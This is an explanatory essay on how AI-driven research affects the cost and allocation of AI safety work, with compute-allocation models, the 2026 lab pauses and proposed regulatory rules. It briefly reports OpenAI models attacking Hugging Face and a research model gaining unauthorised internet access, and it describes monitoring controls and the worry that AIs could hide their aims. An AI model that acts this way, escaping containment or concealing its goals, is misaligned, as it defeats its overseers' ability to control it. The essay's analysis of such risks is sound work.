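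A government could impose the rule instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show why a profit-seeking lab might welcome this, since a rule that also binds its rivals removes the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Labs that call for regulation while they race are therefore not necessarily hypocritical. Critics say the leading labs want regulation because it would protect their profits from new competitors. Both explanations could be true of the same rule. If it kept new labs out, the remaining ones would have fewer rivals to outrun, but they could also charge customers more.

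## What happens to safety work when AI does the research?

By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of the research at Anthropic, and progress there had roughly doubled in speed. People still led most of the work and judged the results. If AI takes over those jobs too, safety research will depend less on how many specialists a lab can hire. It will depend more on how many chips the lab diverts from serving customers or building the next model, and on how long it waits before that model arrives.

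### How far automation has gone

METR based its estimate of a doubling on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The evaluators interviewed staff and compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a capability index rose before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and the evaluators guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The ratio fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models, so part of the speed-up may be a measurement artefact.

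Researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. A model's capability depends on training methods as well as on compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to

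√(labour × experiment compute)

Making research two to three times as fast with the same chips takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, although such self-reports are weak evidence. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress.

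AI is much better at some parts of research than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those tasks have answers that are easy to check. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

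Anthropic has not yet reached rapid full automation, but it could soon. Its business plan depends on its models building their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in speed helps produce the next, which may not happen if models' judgment improves more slowly than their coding.

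### Chips and time become scarce

A lab that wants to double its safety research today has to find and train people with rare skills. If AI can do the same work, the lab can copy its AI researchers instead, but each copy needs chips to run on and more for its experiments. By the formula above, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast.

Labs were already short of chips in 2026. That September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When chips are this scarce, a lab has to take chips for safety work from customers or from capability research. Even a very rich lab faces this choice, because it can't buy data centres that haven't been built yet.

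Time also becomes more valuable. Some safety work, such as a laboratory trial or a month of watching how people use a new model, can't go much faster however many chips a lab has. A six-week test needs no more staff or chips than before, but the faster research becomes, the more progress the lab gives up by waiting for the result.

### Can AI safety research keep up?

Optimists expect AI to speed up safety research as much as capability research. AI systems can try thousands of ways to break a model's safeguards or read millions of its conversations. Anthropic, for example, finished an automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Amodei's argument that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier.

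Pessimists reply that safety results are harder to check. Labs train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so works best when a computer can recognise success. A better training method soon raises benchmark scores, but no benchmark shows whether a safety method will still work on a model clever enough to hide its aims. Designing tests like the ones METR's staff rejected is itself safety work. A lab also has to trust the AIs that do its research. If it suspects that they have aims of their own, it needs people to check their safety work, and skilled people become scarce again.

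Both sides may be right about different kinds of safety work. AI will probably speed up the search for known kinds of failure before it learns to recognise new ones. A lab might then spend most of its safety compute on that search, because the results are easier to count.

Safety research can also fall behind while it is speeding up. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast. The lab then does more safety research each month than before, but half as much for each advance in capability.

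### Who should give up the chips?

Gan's allocation model compares the two possible sources of extra safety compute. A single regulated lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model assumes that automation favours capability research, which becomes ten times as fast over the 18-month takeoff period for the same compute. Safety research learns at a constant rate that depends only on its share of compute, s:

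learning rate = ½ + ½√(s/5%)

Half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as the models the lab has already released. The other half depends on the share of compute the lab dedicates to safety, with diminishing returns. At the starting share of 5%, the lab learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. If it raises the share to 14.8%, it learns 36% faster, and the hazard halves about every six months.

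If all the extra compute comes from customers' share, that share falls from 45% to 35.2%. This is a 22% cut in their compute, but the value of their services falls by only 11.5% because, in the model, value is proportional to the square root of compute. Capability research continues on schedule, and the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period falls from 75% to 57.7%.

If the compute comes from capability research instead, each new level of capability arrives later. Safety researchers get more time to prepare for it, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the benefit of extra preparation time is larger, so each chip taken from capability research lowers the hazard by 25% more than a chip taken from customers. Customers are still affected indirectly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when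 the takeoff period ends.

The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the 14.8% share. It converts Gan's service index into days of average service during the takeoff period.

| Source of the compute | Fall in total hazard | Services customers lose | Fall in hazard per week of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 7 days | 0.033 |
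| Research, if customers could use all the chips freed at the end | 0.041 | 12 days | 0.025 |
| Research, if customers could use none of them | 0.041 | 6 days | 0.044 |

The lab should take compute for safety work from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of its compute after the takeoff period, because they would then lose a lot if that period ended late. Below that threshold, the lab should take compute from capability research as well.

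The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, that value falls off faster, the threshold rises above 100%, and the lab always gives up less by taking compute from research. With a power of three quarters, the threshold falls to 43%, and the lab gives up less by taking compute from customers in both cases in the table. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services support taking compute from research, although customers may respond differently over a longer period. Gan concludes that research's large share of Anthropic's compute also supports taking it from research.

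As customers give up more, each further sacrifice improves safety by less. If they gave up 69% of the value of their services and research continued at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 30%. A rule that also slowed research could lower it to 21% with the same loss to customers, or to 14.5% if customers couldn't use the chips freed from research.

### Why early spending is worth more

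Concentrating safety compute early reduces risk more than holding its share at a constant 14.8%, with the same total loss of value to customers. If the lab puts 25.8% of its compute into safety for about the first 12 months and then returns to 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52.1%, compared with 57.7% under the constant share. A schedule with more steps, which starts above a third and reaches 5% by about month 15, lowers it to about 51%.

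Safety knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger, because the most dangerous models come last. Customers also lose less when the lab uses compute for safety research early. The lab has fewer chips and weaker models then, so a given share of its compute provides less valuable services. These results follow from Gan's formulas.

| Month | Progress from start to final capability | Share of hazard still ahead | Cost to customers of giving up the same share of compute |
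|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 30% | 88% | 2.8 |
| 15 | 50% | 75% | 4.1 |
| 18 | 100% | 0% | 8.5 |

After a year, most of the hazard is still ahead, but the same share of compute costs customers almost three times as much as at the start. Rising costs therefore explain more of the early advantage than falling hazard does, at least until the last few months.

This advantage rests partly on the assumption that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. If more chips also made safety research faster, waiting for the lab to grow would be less of a mistake. Better AI researchers could also make waiting more attractive. But Gan finds that even if safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff period, safety's share should still fall relative to customers' share. Waiting would make sense only if productivity rose more than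 3.2-fold, and even that might not be enough.

These are scenario results, not forecasts, and they rest on the same assumed starting risk and takeoff period as Gan's race between three labs. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period. In a test where danger continued afterwards, the constant 14.8% share left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The case for spending early is more convincing than any of the percentages, because it requires only that knowledge gained on weaker models still helps with stronger ones and that customers lose less when the lab is smaller.

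### What slowing down has cost

No lab is known to put a third of its compute into safety, but both leading labs gave up some time in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training, for two weeks according to Axios, and moved resources towards safety.

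The August pause had little visible effect on sales. Astra was on the market by September 11, and demand for it forced OpenAI to turn away new Pro subscribers. OpenAI might have sold more with an earlier release, but it was already short of chips to serve its existing customers.

OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models this time, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model again gave it reason to stop by gaining limited access to the internet. The pause would have wasted about $750 million if half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 pays for research and every research chip sat idle for those 11 days. The real figure is probably much lower, because the pause covered only some of the research and OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

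The lost time may have cost more than the chips. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that finishes a month later than planned loses about 2.75% of its expected value. At that rate, an eleven-day delay would cost 1%, or about $8.5 billion for a company worth $852 billion. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise that harm, since it wants rivals to accept the same limits. But it paused while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic, so a serious enough scare can outweigh the pressure to race, at least for a couple of weeks.

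Permanent precautions could cost more than either pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls the company now uses. Frontier training has no live internet access, and staff must review a model before anyone in the company can use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training stops automatically if a monitor detects a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has not said how much these controls slow its research.

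Employees had asked for slower progress before either pause. On July 28, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers didn't ask any lab to stop, so the letter cost the labs nothing directly. But signers who own shares in their employers could lose money if governments acted on it, so the letter is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a statement from a company's publicists.

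Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In October, Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. But he wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside labs, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

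Anthropic also took two steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. By the same rough calculation as for OpenAI, finishing six weeks late would cost a lab almost 4% of its value. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the law to slow rivals too, or thought the delay would cost little because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers.

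The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. If a new model makes research g times as fast as the old one, waiting w days to use it loses

w × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress. With a model that makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses about two days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would lose 10 to 15. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the figures would be 7 days and 30 to 45. Anthropic's wait is therefore a small sacrifice now, but it would become a larger one if automation accelerated.

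In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic, the company calling for limits, is also winning the race. A limit that slows every lab equally could help keep Anthropic in front. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that limits would fail to reduce the danger.

### Rules that fix spending in advance

A lab can drop a voluntary delay when it becomes too expensive, so some proposals would set limits before then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines four options from the AI Futures Project. They differ in what a regulator must be able to check.

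| Rule | Example | What the regulator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the lab classifies its compute |
| Pause | No work on stronger models, and all compute for customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Delay before new models do research | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company each month | The danger itself |

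The delay may be the easiest to enforce, since a regulator only needs to know which model the lab's researchers are using. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of it.

By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 12% if a lab followed the example's minimum compute shares throughout the takeoff period. Most of the benefit comes from slowing capability research, which gets only 5% of compute in the example. If capability research stayed at 50%, raising safety's share to 25% would lower the chance only to about 46%. The minimum shares would also lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. That delay of about 15 months is three months longer than *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows before a rival might overtake the lab.

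A minimum share guarantees an amount of effort, but not a level of safety. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, the lab could obey the rule and still be in far more danger than the regulator intended. A risk ceiling limits the danger itself, so a lab that reaches the limit has to slow down and move compute to safety, however long that takes.

A strict ceiling can therefore conflict with a deadline. In the scenario, the final model without extra protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If the lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months and also needs some of its compute to build the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as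 assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

A lab could meet both by doing safety research first and developing stronger models afterwards. Because compute quadruples in a year, a lab that waits 12 months can then follow its original research schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose the least when the plan starts with 7.5 months of learning, which takes away about 4% of the value of five years of services. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13% under a version that puts all the spare compute into safety, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

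A ceiling on monthly risk is hard to enforce because nobody can measure that risk. Outside assessors would have to judge it from tests and arguments, and a lab losing billions of dollars for each month of delay would have good reason to dispute their estimate. Compute is easier to observe. The 6% auditing error could hide a whole safety budget today, but it would matter much less if the safety minimum were 25%.

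A lab could still meet a minimum share by relabelling capability work as safety research. Accurate labelling would still leave a problem, because some real safety research also makes models more capable. Gan estimates how much a regulator loses by choosing a fixed division of compute before knowing which of 13 assumptions about how safety research works is true. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk. In the other three it can reach 5.9 points, because a regulator who knew that safety work also advanced capability could require more of it without further delaying the lab.

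The AI Futures Project's requirement that labs publish their safety research would help outsiders spot capability research labeled as safety work. But publishing would also give every rival any real advance in capability. Labs might respond by choosing safety projects from which competitors would learn nothing useful, even if other projects would reduce the danger more.
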